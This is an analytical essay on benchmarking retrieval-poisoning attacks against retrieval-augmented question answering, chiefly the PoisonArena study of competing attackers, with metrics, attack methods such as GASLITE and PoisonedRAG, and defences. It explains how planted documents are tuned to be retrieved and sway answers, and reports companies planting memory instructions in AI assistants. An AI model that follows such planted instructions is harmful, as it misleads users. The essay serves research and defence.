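# Benchmarks for retrieval poisoning with several adversaries: what a fair comparison of attacks and defences requires

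## Retrieval poisoning and how it is measured with one attacker

Retrieval poisoning is an attack on question-answering systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search component fetches documents relevant to a query, and a large language model writes an answer from them. The attacker adds documents to the searched collection so that the system retrieves them and gives an answer the attacker chose. Developers adopted RAG because a language model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes outputs made-up facts. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity both use RAG.

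An attacker can poison retrieval by adding or editing documents in the sources a system draws on, without changing the language model or its training data. Anyone can put up a web page, and an insider can add a file to a company's knowledge base. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the documents in Wikipedia.

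Poisoning a RAG system to produce a chosen wrong answer is one of several kinds of attack. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts attacks on RAG by whether they damage accuracy, fairness or privacy. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) separates poisoning attacks that aim at a particular false answer from denial-of-service attacks, in which the planted text makes the system refuse to answer. Benchmarks are meant to compare such attacks, and the defences against them, on equal terms. Whether they do so depends on how they count results, which is easiest to follow with a single attacker.

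### How a RAG system answers a question

Suppose a user asks for the name of the highest mountain. The system holds a corpus, which in the experiments is usually a large public one: the Wikipedia corpus that accompanies Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, has 2,681,468 passages. A retriever turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and compares it with the embedding of every passage. In the usual notation the score of a document d for a query q is

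score(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d)),

where f and g are the encoders for questions and documents (sometimes the same encoder) and sim is a dot product or a cosine. The retriever passes on the k documents with the highest scores, the top-k. With k = 5, the generator, which is the language model, receives the question, five passages about high mountains and an instruction to answer from them. It replies "Mount Everest".

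Now an attacker who wants the answer "Mount Fuji" adds five passages that assert it. Four of them outscore most of the genuine passages and take four of the five places. The generator reads four passages supporting Fuji and one supporting Everest, and replies "Mount Fuji". The retriever found relevant text and the generator followed it, so neither malfunctioned.

Deployed systems often have more stages than this. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a second model, the reranker, reorders the retriever's candidates before they reach the generator. According to *Confundo* (2026), practical systems also split documents into chunks and index each chunk separately, which makes no difference in evaluations on very short texts but can break an attack on longer ones.

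### The two tasks of a poisoned document

A poisoned document has to reach the top-k and then change the answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A document that only repeats the user's question will rank very high, but it contains no false claim that could change the answer. A persuasive forgery that the retriever ranks two-hundredth will never reach the generator.

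Their experiments include simple attacks that manage only one of the tasks. On Natural Questions, planting copies of the question filled the top-k but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. Another attack, taken from work on jailbreaking, optimises text to influence the language model but not to be retrieved. None of its documents reached the top-k, and it scored 2%. Since the generator received no planted text, the 2% presumably reflects mistakes the system would have made anyway, so scores this low are best treated as zero.

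How hard each task is depends on the corpus. A forged text given no special help with retrieval produced the target answer for 69% of the Natural Questions items and all of the items from HotpotQA, another question set built on Wikipedia. Within one attack, some attempts can also fail at retrieval and others at generation. Zhang, Go and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications*, hid text in 30 documents and tested them on a working application. The hidden text reached the language model in 26 cases and changed the answer in 20.

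### Attack success rate and retrieval F1

Each of the two tasks has its own score. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's target answer, and accuracy is the share in which it gives the correct answer. Suppose that, under attack, a system gives the target answer to seven of ten questions, the correct answer to two, and "I don't know" to one. The ASR is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.2, so a reader cannot work out accuracy from ASR alone. When Zhang and colleagues measured both in their RAG Security Bench, one version of PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 62% on Natural Questions and accuracy was 27%, so at least 11% of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

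Zou and colleagues used substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the reply. Unlike exact matching, it counts "The highest mountain is Mount Fuji" as a success when the target answer is "Mount Fuji", but it also counts a reply that mentions Mount Fuji only to reject it. They compared substring matching with their own reading of the replies for ten combinations of attack and language model. Substring matching gave a higher success rate in eight of the ten, by as much as eight percentage points.

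Retrieval F1 measures the first task alone. Precision is the poisoned share of the top-k, recall is the share of the attacker's documents that the retriever returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean. In the mountain example, four of the five retrieved documents are poisoned and the retriever returned four of the five planted ones. Precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is F1. If an attacker plants n documents and h of them reach the top-k, the formula reduces to

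F1 = 2h / (k + n).

An F1 of 1 is therefore possible only when k equals n. With ten retrieved documents and five planted ones, an attacker who gets all five retrieved scores 10/15, or 0.67. With five retrieved documents and one planted, the maximum is 0.33. Comparing F1 between experiments with different settings makes little sense unless one first divides each score by its maximum. F1 is also the same whether the poisoned documents come first or last in the list.

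### The PoisonedRAG protocol

Most later single-attacker tests resemble the one that Zou and colleagues ran in 2024. They attacked 100 factual questions drawn at random from a dataset, in batches of ten, with no question repeated. They used GPT-4 to generate one wrong answer per question and replaced any that turned out to be correct. They planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts per question. The default retriever was Contriever, an open model from Meta, and the default generator was Google's PaLM 2. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS MARCO, a set drawn from web search.

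An attacker with white-box access to a component can read its internals, such as the retriever's weights, while one with black-box access can at most observe its outputs. Zou and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker, but their black-box attacker could not even query the retriever. Neither attacker could read the corpus or query the generator. The black-box attack still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, whose corpus holds 8.8 million texts.

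The aim was to show that an outsider with five short texts per question can control the answers of a system with millions of documents. The design suits that purpose because factual questions can be scored automatically and a sample of 100 is easily enough to distinguish 97% from 3%. The sample is too small to distinguish 97% from 94%, since the sampling error at such high rates is around four points in either direction.

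The protocol is less useful for ranking attacks, mainly because k, the number of retrieved texts, equals n, the number of planted texts. When all five planted texts reach the top five, the generator sees no genuine document, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would succeed against one. Zou and colleagues observed that ASR falls once k exceeds n and clean documents enter the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later restricted the attacker to one text per question.

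Attack success also depends on the retriever. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that one passage tuned to Contriever appeared in the top 20 for 84% of unseen Natural Questions items. The same method achieved 1% against ANCE, another retriever. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) compared nine retrievers and also found Contriever unusually easy to attack. But PoisonedRAG's black-box attack did about as well against ANCE (95%) as against Contriever. A benchmark that uses only Contriever may therefore overstate the success of some attacks much more than others.

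### Seven attacks and three kinds of defence

In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on seven attacks as groundwork for PoisonArena, their benchmark with several attackers. These seven attacks also appear below.

- GASLITE: Ben-Tov and Sharif use the retriever's weights to tune a passage until it ranks near the top for the target questions.
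- PoisonedRAG (white-box): Zou and colleagues combine a text that supports the target answer with wording tuned on the retriever's weights.
- PoisonedRAG (black-box): the supporting text stays, and a copy of the target question takes the place of the tuned wording.
- AdvDecoding: Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, steer a language model to write readable documents that serve both tasks.
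- CorpusPoison: Zhong and colleagues use the retriever's weights to make passages rank high for many questions, and count retrieval alone as success.
- ContentPoison: Zhang and colleagues hide text, tuned on the generator's internals, in documents that look normal to a human reader.
- GARAG: Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*, use a genetic algorithm to find small typing errors that upset the retriever and the generator.

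"Black-box" has more than one meaning in this list. AdvDecoding needs only black-box access to the retriever, but its attacker may query the encoder as often as necessary, and PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker may not do this. Chen and colleagues also had to adapt some of the attacks to compare them. CorpusPoison had no target answer, so they added one. GARAG does not aim at a particular answer, so they credited it with the wrong answers that they could not attribute to a rival attack or to hallucination by the model.

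The table gives their results with one attacker at a time. The tests used 100 Natural Questions items (20 for ContentPoison, which is slow to run), with Contriever as the retriever and Llama 3 8B as the generator. The attacker planted five documents, and the retriever returned five.

| Attack | ASR | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84% | 0.98 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 74% | 0.97 |
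| AdvDecoding | 49% | 0.99 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 0.85 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 0.45 |
| GARAG | 7% | 0.63 |

The two columns are less strongly correlated than Chen and colleagues suggest. AdvDecoding has the second-highest F1 but fails on half the questions. Results for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions also show a loose relationship across studies. Its F1 was 0.96 in the original paper, 0.97 here and 0.96 in the RAG Security Bench, while its ASR was 97%, 74% and 62%. Retrieval hardly changed, so the gap in ASR must come from the generator, the choice of questions or the judging. ASR therefore depends on the system attacked as well as the attack.

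Defences fall into three broad families. One is filters, which try to detect and remove poisoned material. *TrustRAG* (2025) splits the retrieved documents into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one, because texts from one attacker tend to resemble each other. It then uses the model's own knowledge as a check. *GuardRAG* (2026) also filters after retrieval, and *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for traces of poisoning in the language model's internal activations. All of these filters depend on some difference between planted and ordinary text, and researchers often test them on poison sets with tell-tale features.

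A second family isolates documents and aggregates the results. In RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose, the language model answers separately from small groups of passages, and the system keeps only the keywords that turn up in enough of those answers. One bad passage can then spoil only one group. (Another version combines the models' word-by-word predictions instead.)

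The remaining approach keeps every document and prompts the model to weigh them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, InstructRAG does this with examples in the prompt that show the model how to assess each document. Against a single black-box PoisonedRAG attacker, it raised ASR from 74% to 87%.

### Ranking attacks and testing defences

An experimenter can use a benchmark to find out which attack is stronger or how well a defence protects users. To rank attacks, the experimenter holds the system fixed, gives every attacker the same means and compares their success rates. Clean accuracy matters little here, except to confirm that the system works when it is not under attack.

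ASR alone is not enough to judge a defence. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless, so the experimenter also has to count correct answers, both with and without an attack. The choice of attack also matters more when testing a defence. Xiang and colleagues warn that a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, and the results for TrustRAG support this. In Chen and colleagues' single-attacker test, TrustRAG cut the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 74% to 5%, but that of GASLITE only from 87% to 80%.

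RobustRAG avoids this dependence by proving a lower bound on accuracy. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays correct whatever a limited number of malicious passages contain. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, the defended system answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38%. The defence also reduced ASR from over 90% to about 10% against the known attacks they tested. That result looks better than the proven bound, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against new attacks.

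With one attacker, the two purposes are compatible, since a lower ASR usually means fewer users get a false answer. This may not hold when several attackers poison the same question, because one attacker can fail when the system gives another attacker's false answer instead.

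## What counts as several adversaries

A corpus with twenty planted pages may have twenty attackers or one. Conflicting false answers can come from two rivals, or from one person who wants to hide the correct answer. To count adversaries, an experimenter has to know who decides what to plant and whether one party's success rules out another's.

### Four arrangements of attackers

Here, an adversary is a party that chooses for itself what to plant, with its own budget and aim. The aim can be broader than a target answer. In *Needle-in-RAG*, a study of how to trace a bad reply back to the planted text behind it, Cui and Liu (2026) define the aim as an output that meets some condition the attacker chooses. The condition could be "the reply names Mount Fuji" or "the reply is a refusal". Two adversaries compete if no reply could meet both of their conditions.

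Parties whose conditions are compatible may be colluding (planning together) or may be strangers who happen to want the same thing. Sybil identities are accounts or websites that look like separate parties but belong to one attacker. The table applies these terms to the question about the highest mountain.

| Arrangement | Parties deciding | Aims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing attackers | Two or more | Incompatible | One party plants pages for Mount Fuji, another for K2 |
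| Independent attackers with compatible aims | Two or more | Compatible | Two strangers both plant pages for Mount Fuji |
| Colluding attackers | Two or more | Compatible, with a shared plan | Two firms agree to promote Mount Fuji and divide the work |
| One attacker with Sybil identities | One | A single aim | One person promotes Mount Fuji through twenty accounts |

Colluders and a Sybil attacker can plant the same documents. In an evaluation they differ mainly in budget. If the rules allow five documents per attacker, two colluders may plant ten between them, but a Sybil attacker who plants a hundred through twenty accounts has broken the limit. It is hard to tell from the text how many people wrote it. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack in which one party varies the style of its passages and the part each plays in supporting the false answer.

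### The PoisonArena threat model

Chen and colleagues posted PoisonArena in May 2025 and published it at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. Their benchmark covers only competing attackers. For a question q, each attacker Aᵢ has a wrong target answer aᵢ, and no two attackers in a contest have the same one. To supply these answers, they asked GPT-4o for eight plausible wrong answers per question, then checked by hand that the eight were about equally easy to pass off as true. They left out questions with only a few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions.

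Each attacker may add a fixed number of documents, five per question in the main tests, but may not delete or change anything already in the corpus. The total number of poisoned documents therefore grows with the number of attackers, so four attackers add twenty documents for a question, while the retriever returns five documents per question.

The attackers know some of the users' queries and may have white-box or black-box access to the retriever. They can query the generator and may know its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a language model processes, but they are not allowed to see the generator's internal states. Some of the attacks break this rule. Chen and colleagues note that AdvDecoding and GARAG rely on those states, so the researchers used documents tuned on an open model to attack closed models like GPT-4o.

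No attacker can see another's method, choice of queries or wording, and they all plant their documents at the same time. In a side experiment with two attackers, the second could read the first one's documents before writing its own, and this sometimes helped it a great deal.

In *PoisonArena*, Chen and colleagues consider it realistic that attackers know nothing about each other, and compare this to political information warfare. The assumption is doubtful for a public corpus, because anyone who can search the corpus can also read what rivals have put there. Researchers who study competitive search, in which publishers edit their pages to outrank each other, usually assume the opposite. In *CSP* (2025), a simulator for such contests, players revise their documents in rounds. After each round, they learn the ranking and can read the other documents in it. *PoisonArena*'s assumption fits better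 where attackers can add to a corpus but not search it, or where nobody expects a rival.

How far the attackers' aims conflict depends on the scoring. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe the attackers' claims as "mutually exclusive misinformation" on the project page for the earlier version of *PoisonArena*. The threat model in the 2026 paper also gives the attackers mutually exclusive goals, although the introduction says only that the targets are "often" exclusive. The scoring does not enforce this exclusivity. Suppose one attacker wants the system to name Elon Musk as the head of OpenAI and another wants it to name Mark Zuckerberg. If the system replies that the head is either Musk or Zuckerberg, *PoisonArena* counts a success for both attackers, so their targets are different but compatible. The attackers would fully compete only if success required the reply to give one attacker's answer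 and no other.

### Hard cases

Two attackers who independently promote the same wrong answer are separate adversaries but not rivals. PoisonArena cannot represent this case because it always assigns attackers different answers. If each attacker plants five pages for Mount Fuji, the corpus contains ten poisoned pages, and the reply "Mount Fuji" counts as a success for both, even if the retriever returned pages from only one of them. ASR alone can't be used to tell which attacker was responsible, though a record of the retrieved documents would help. For the user, the situation is much the same as facing a single attacker who has ten documents and two writing styles.

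A person with twenty accounts is one adversary, even if the accounts contradict each other. Someone who only wants to hide the correct answer might have some accounts promote Fuji and others K2, and would be satisfied with either. Conflicting planted documents in a real corpus therefore don't by themselves show that rival adversaries planted them.

An attacker who wants a refusal competes with one who wants a false answer, because a reply cannot both decline to answer and assert that Fuji is the highest mountain. Cui and Liu cite work in which a single "blocker" document reliably made a system refuse particular questions. PoisonArena has no such attacker and would score a refusal as a failure for every attacker. Adding one would be fairly easy, because the prompt already gives the generator a fixed sentence to use when it doesn't know the answer. That sentence could serve as the target, as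 long as the experimenter subtracts the refusals that occur without any attack.

Some attackers can achieve their aims without changing the answer. In *CODE* (2026), the attacker wants the model to do more reasoning while still answering correctly. This attacker competes with anyone promoting a false answer, but ASR would not measure its success.

Under PoisonArena's definition, an honest publisher who tunes a true page so that it ranks higher is not an adversary, because the answer on the page is right. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) draws a similar line between white-hat edits, which don't degrade a document's quality, and black-hat ones such as spam. The line is clear enough for a question about a mountain's height, but much less clear for "best SPF 50 sunscreen", one of Chen and colleagues' examples of a query worth attacking. That query has no agreed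 correct answer, and every manufacturer praises its own product.

Honest publishers still affect the result, because they compete for the same places in the top-k. In a benchmark corpus, nobody improves the genuine passages when poisoned documents outrank them. On the web, the owners of genuine pages would probably respond if the query were commercial, so attacks may be easier in the benchmark.

Rivals may also prepare for different wordings of a question. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers aim at an event rather than a literal query, such as "Does Trump support abortion?" or "Will Trump overturn the abortion law if elected?" A retriever may well place these two close together, but they are different questions and can have different answers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues covers only paraphrases of the same question. GPT-4o wrote ten for each question. The attackers tuned their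 documents on five, apparently the same five for all of them, and the other five served as the test. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can still conflict when none of them knows the user's exact words, but not what happens when rivals have prepared for different wordings.

A workable rule is to check whether documents from both attackers can reach the top-k for the query as the user types it. If they can, the attackers compete on that query, whatever wording each had in mind. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) is closer to this situation than PoisonArena because it models publishers who each want a document to rank highly for several queries at once. However, its publishers compete for rank, not over what a language model answers.

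### The argument for testing with several attackers

Chen and colleagues base their case for a multi-attacker benchmark on four claims: several parties are interested in valuable queries, a method that works for one party is available to others, their attacks target the same queries at the same time, and this overlap changes what the system answers.

The claim about interest is hard to dispute for elections, products and share prices, but it applies less well to the questions in the benchmark. One example in Chen and colleagues' prompts asks who plays Rey in *Star Wars*, and few people have an interest in falsifying the answer. Their example of everyday rivalry, "Is Xbox better than Nintendo Switch?", is a yes-or-no question, a type they left out of the benchmark. The omission is understandable, because a factual yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if two parties promote different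 answers, one of them is promoting the truth.

There is good evidence that manipulation methods spread. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation. Typically, a company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicked it, the assistant received a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made code and website plugins, which sellers advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI systems. With these tools, a company needs almost no skill to copy its competitors.

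There is also good evidence, at least in the laboratory, that rival attacks change outcomes. All seven attacks in PoisonArena succeeded less often against rivals than alone. Some of that loss follows from arithmetic, because the success rates of attackers with incompatible aims cannot add up to more than 100%. Competition also changed which attacks did best, which is a more informative result.

### Do rivals meet on the same query?

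The remaining claim, that attacks occur at the same time and target the same query, has the weakest support. Chen and colleagues list seven areas in which they say competing attacks have occurred or are likely: elections, online shopping, financial markets, "meme stocks", local services, music streaming and public health. The cases include political groups that edited fact-checking pages during the 2024 US election and networks of fake locksmiths that competed for calls through Google Maps. Chen and colleagues label the cases "publicly reported" but cite no reports, and their ethics statement describes all of the paper's examples as "purely hypothetical". Most of the cases also involve reviews, map listings or playlists rather than a language model answering from a corpus. They are useful illustrations, especially the locksmiths, but they don't document that such attacks coincide.

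Microsoft found 31 real companies, in 14 industries, using the same technique within the same two months. At least one industry must have had three or more of them, but Microsoft doesn't say whether any two wanted to be recommended for the same thing, so the findings don't show rivals competing on one query. The technique also creates fewer opportunities for conflict than retrieval poisoning does, because it alters the memory of one user's assistant. Two companies can compete there only if the same person has clicked on both of their buttons, whereas a page planted in a shared corpus can compete with a rival page whenever anyone asks the question they target.

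Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, observed real rivalry on the same query in contests they arranged themselves. 52 students wrote short texts for 31 search queries. Five students competed on each query (six on one of them), and each student took part in three contests. The contests ran for eight rounds, and students earned course credit for ranking highly. They didn't know how the ranking worked, but from the second round on they could read everyone's text and see how it had ranked. First place changed hands often. All but two students won at least once, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24 times.

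Losing students gradually made their texts more like those of recent winners. Raifer and colleagues explain why this is sensible when the ranking function is secret. Their model places every possible document on a line from 0 to 1, with scores that rise to a single peak and fall away on both sides. Suppose a publisher at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6. If the peak were below 0.3, the document at 0.3 would have won, so moving further down is pointless. Moving up towards 0.6 may bring a win, and it incurs a smaller penalty than jumping past the winner, since the model slightly penalises every change. The ranking function in the student contests did not have a single peak, but the students behaved much as if it did.

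*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites contests that showed the same imitation among people, between people and software agents that edit documents, and among such agents alone. If poisoners on an open corpus did the same, their documents would grow more alike in wording while still promoting different answers. A contest in which each poisoner plants documents once, without seeing the others', would miss this. However, Raifer and colleagues' students were writing legitimate texts for a search engine, not trying to spread false answers. Their experiment shows how rivals behave when they compete, but it does not measure how often such competition occurs.

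*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked for the same pattern on the real web. It used monthly archived copies from 2008 of pages that ranked highly for a set of test queries in a 2009 crawl. Pages that rose to first place tended to become more like earlier first-placed pages, and over time the pages used more of the query words. The paper notes that there is no explicit evidence that the owners were trying to rank for those queries. The rankings also came from the researchers' own retrieval model, so the owners never saw them. In addition, the study chose pages that ranked well in 2009, so their earlier versions would probably match the queries less closely even if nobody had been competing.

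So neither Microsoft's report nor the research on ranking contests documents two parties poisoning the same query. Researchers could look for this by collecting the top pages for a fixed set of commercial queries every week and checking whether different owners had planted text in favour of conflicting answers. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect competing attacks on public corpora, but their existence has not been established. Chen and colleagues' remark that dozens or even hundreds of attackers may contest a single query is speculation.

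### When one attacker is enough

For many systems, it isn't reasonable to expect rival attackers. A company's internal knowledge base might face one dishonest employee, and it is hard to see why a second would promote a different false answer to the same question at the same time. Chen and colleagues treat success without rivals as the upper bound on what an attack can do. For a private corpus, that upper bound is the relevant figure, and a score averaged over contests with rivals would understate the danger.

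Another, more theoretical objection applies to public corpora too. One attacker with the combined budget of several independent attackers could plant anything they could. RobustRAG's proofs, for instance, assume a limit on the total number of malicious passages, regardless of how many people wrote them.

Most defences, however, have no such proof. Researchers test them against particular attack methods, and when there is only one attacker, all the documents planted for a question are normally written to support the same target answer. The planted documents in such tests never contradict each other, and adding a rival attacker is a simple way to introduce contradictions.

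## How attacks perform when they compete

Chen and colleagues tested their seven attacks alone, in pairs, in groups of three and four, and in groups of random size. They used the same questions, retriever and generator as in their single-attacker test. Each attacker again planted five documents per question, the same number the system retrieved. Each attacker in a contest used a different method.

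The paired tests matched each of the seven attacks against every other, for 21 pairings. In the random groups, each round drew one question and two to seven attackers, gave each attacker a different wrong answer, and checked which of those answers appeared in the reply. An attack's m-ASR is the share of its rounds in which the reply contained its answer. Chen and colleagues used the same rounds to fit the competitive coefficient θ, a single strength score for each attack.

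In the table, each figure for pairs is an attack's average result against its six opponents, calculated from the published result for each pairing.

| Attack | Alone (s-ASR) | Pairs (average) | Random groups (m-ASR) | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 87.3% | 57.7% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2% | 58.1% | 12.3% | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8% | 43.1% | 7.6% | −0.23 |
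| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 36.4% | 10.6% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 25.6% | 6.2% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 7.3% | 0.8% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 3.1% | 0.6% | −0.56 |

A single rival reduced the average success rate of every attack except GASLITE. With four attackers, most methods were below 20%, white-box PoisonedRAG was at about 20%, and ContentPoison was close to zero. GASLITE reportedly stayed above 80%.

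### Five places to divide

Most of this pattern comes from the retriever. When the system retrieves five documents and each attacker plants five, an attacker's retrieval F1 is the fraction of the five retrieved documents that it planted, so the F1 scores of all the attackers in a contest can't add up to more than 1.

A test with one attacker doesn't show how several attackers will divide the retrieved places. Suppose the best genuine passages for a question have a retrieval score of 0.60, one attacker's documents score 0.70, and another's score 0.90. Alone, each attacker fills all five places and has an F1 of 1. Together, the second attacker fills all five and the first gets none. F1 in a single-attacker test shows whether planted documents outrank the genuine passages, but not by how much, and that margin determines which attacker's documents are retrieved when they compete.

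GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG performed almost equally well when tested alone, with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.98 and success rates only three points apart. When they competed, GASLITE took 99.95% of the places and succeeded in 87% of tests, while PoisonedRAG succeeded in 0.05%. Both methods use the retriever's weights, so access doesn't explain the difference. GASLITE pushes its documents much higher up the ranking than it would need to without a rival. It took at least 99% of the places against every opponent.

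Chen and colleagues also varied the number of documents each attacker could plant, from one to five. As the number rose, GASLITE succeeded more often and the other attacks less often. One would expect this when attackers compete for places in the top five results. An attacker limited to one document leaves four places for others, but with five documents the same attacker can fill every place if they rank highest.

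### When most of the places are not enough

Retrieval doesn't settle every contest. The next table covers the six pairings among the four attacks that were neither dominant nor very weak.

| Pairing | Share of places | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG: white-box v. black-box | 69% v. 31% | 62% v. 30% |
| AdvDecoding v. PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 41% v. 58% | 30% v. 57% |
| AdvDecoding v. PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 66% v. 34% | 39% v. 34% |
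| CorpusPoison v. AdvDecoding | 69% v. 31% | 24% v. 40% |
| CorpusPoison v. PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 64% v. 36% | 24% v. 58% |
| CorpusPoison v. PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73% v. 27% | 25% v. 47% |

CorpusPoison lost all three of its contests, although it supplied most of the retrieved documents in each. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, it had an average of 3.7 documents in the top five and PoisonedRAG had 1.3, yet the system gave PoisonedRAG's answer nearly twice as often. This is probably because Chen and colleagues adapted CorpusPoison simply by joining the wrong answer to the optimised wording, and one or two passages that argue for an answer seem to influence the system more than three or four that only contain one.

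Retrieval F1 also doesn't show how highly an attack's passages rank. CorpusPoison had an F1 of 0.85 when run alone, well below the 0.97 to 0.99 of three other attacks, yet it took most of the retrieved places when competing with them. It presumably fails outright for some questions but ranks very high when it works.

To separate the two tasks, Chen and colleagues took the single best document from each method and inserted it directly into the retrieved results, so that retrieval could not fail. They left out GARAG. The success rates were:

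- GASLITE: 74%
- PoisonedRAG (white-box): 73%
- PoisonedRAG (black-box): 61%
- ContentPoison: 48%
- AdvDecoding: 42%
- CorpusPoison: 39%

The six figures add up to 337%. If all six documents had competed in the same test, the average reply would have contained more than three false answers, so the figures almost certainly come from six separate tests. They measure how persuasive each method's best document is, but not how it performs alongside a document that contradicts it.

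Even so, the test helps to explain the contests. Black-box PoisonedRAG's text is about 20 points more persuasive than AdvDecoding's, so AdvDecoding must have narrowly won their contest by holding two-thirds of the places. ContentPoison did better with one guaranteed document (48%) than with five that the retriever had to find (36%), so retrieval is its main weakness, and a rival makes that weakness much worse.

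GASLITE leads white-box PoisonedRAG by 1.4 points in this test, a difference far too small to be meaningful on 100 questions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take its first place as a sign that its misleading content is "highly optimized". GPT-4o wrote the supporting text for the attacks' misleading documents, so they should be similarly persuasive. GASLITE dominates contests because its documents are retrieved more successfully.

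They also conclude that an attacker with limited resources should concentrate on retrieval, but CorpusPoison is a clear counterexample. Better retrieval decides a contest when it pushes the rival's texts off the retrieved list entirely, or when the two attackers' texts are about equally persuasive.

### Does competition change the ranking?

The project page for PoisonArena describes an "Inversion of Attack Efficacy", and Chen and colleagues' first finding is that strong attacks may lose to weaker ones under competition. Of the 21 possible pairs of attacks in their main results, only AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG rank in a different order by θ than by s-ASR. In the paired tests with Llama 3 8B, the attack with the higher s-ASR wins in 20 of the 21 pairs, and the exception is AdvDecoding's win over black-box PoisonedRAG. Averaging each attack's results over its six opponents removes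 this exception.

The one reversal also depends on which model generates the answers. AdvDecoding won by five points on Llama 3 8B, by 22 on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and by one on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. On Vicuna 7B, another open model, it lost by 34 points (24% to 59%). The generator has no influence on retrieval, and the published F1 scores are the same for all four models. The models differed in how they treated a set of conflicting documents, most of which were usually AdvDecoding's. With 100 questions, the choice of questions could easily explain a five-point gap, but not a swing from 22 points ahead to 34 behind.

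The order changes in eight of the 84 comparisons across the four generators. One of the eight looks like a clerical error. On Llama 3.2 3B, ContentPoison is listed as beating CorpusPoison by 45% to 13%. But its F1 of 0.08 in that pairing means an average of 0.4 ContentPoison documents in the top five, so at most about 39% of the questions can have had one. CorpusPoison won easily on the other three generators, so the two figures were probably swapped.

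Other tests by Chen and colleagues give the claim more support:

- On mMARCO, a multilingual question set, white-box PoisonedRAG was ahead of GASLITE alone (88% to 83%) but far behind it in random groups (11% to 51%).
- When the system retrieved ten documents instead of five, ContentPoison was fourth of the seven alone, with 44%, and last in random groups, with 0.8%. Its results come from only 20 questions, but a drop of that size is not noise.
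- In the same ten-document test, white-box PoisonedRAG was behind the black-box version alone (54% to 67%) and slightly ahead in groups (16% to 14%). The 54% is suspect, because the same attack scored 81% on paraphrased questions, which ought to be harder.

Another experiment simulated 1,000 rounds to check whether the attack with the highest s-ASR in each group won. It often didn't, which the paper presents as evidence that s-ASR is a poor predictor. The test is less informative than it looks, because a round can end with no winner. GASLITE won 58% of its rounds in the main test, so always predicting a GASLITE win would be wrong in 42% of them, even though predicting any other attack would be right no more often. A fairer test would leave out the rounds in which every attacker failed.

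Competition changes the order of the attacks most in retrieval. When the attacks are ranked by F1 in random groups instead of F1 alone, four of the 21 pairs swap order, and CorpusPoison moves up in three of those four. Because its text is weak, this has little effect on which attack changes the answer.

Competition changes the gaps between attacks much more than their order. GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG are three points apart when each attacks alone and 45 points apart in random groups. A benchmark that tests one attacker at a time would rank them correctly, but its users would reasonably conclude that the two are about equally strong.

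### How much of the fall competition explains

The fall in success is better supported than the reordering, since it appears in the pairs, the larger groups and the random groups. But its size is easy to misread, because competition alone lowers each attack's success rate. If all seven attacks were equally strong and the system always gave exactly one attacker's answer, each attack would win half of its two-party rounds, a third of its three-party rounds, and so on. With every group size from two to seven equally likely, each attack's m-ASR would be 22%. White-box PoisonedRAG's 12% is therefore better compared with 22% than with 84%.

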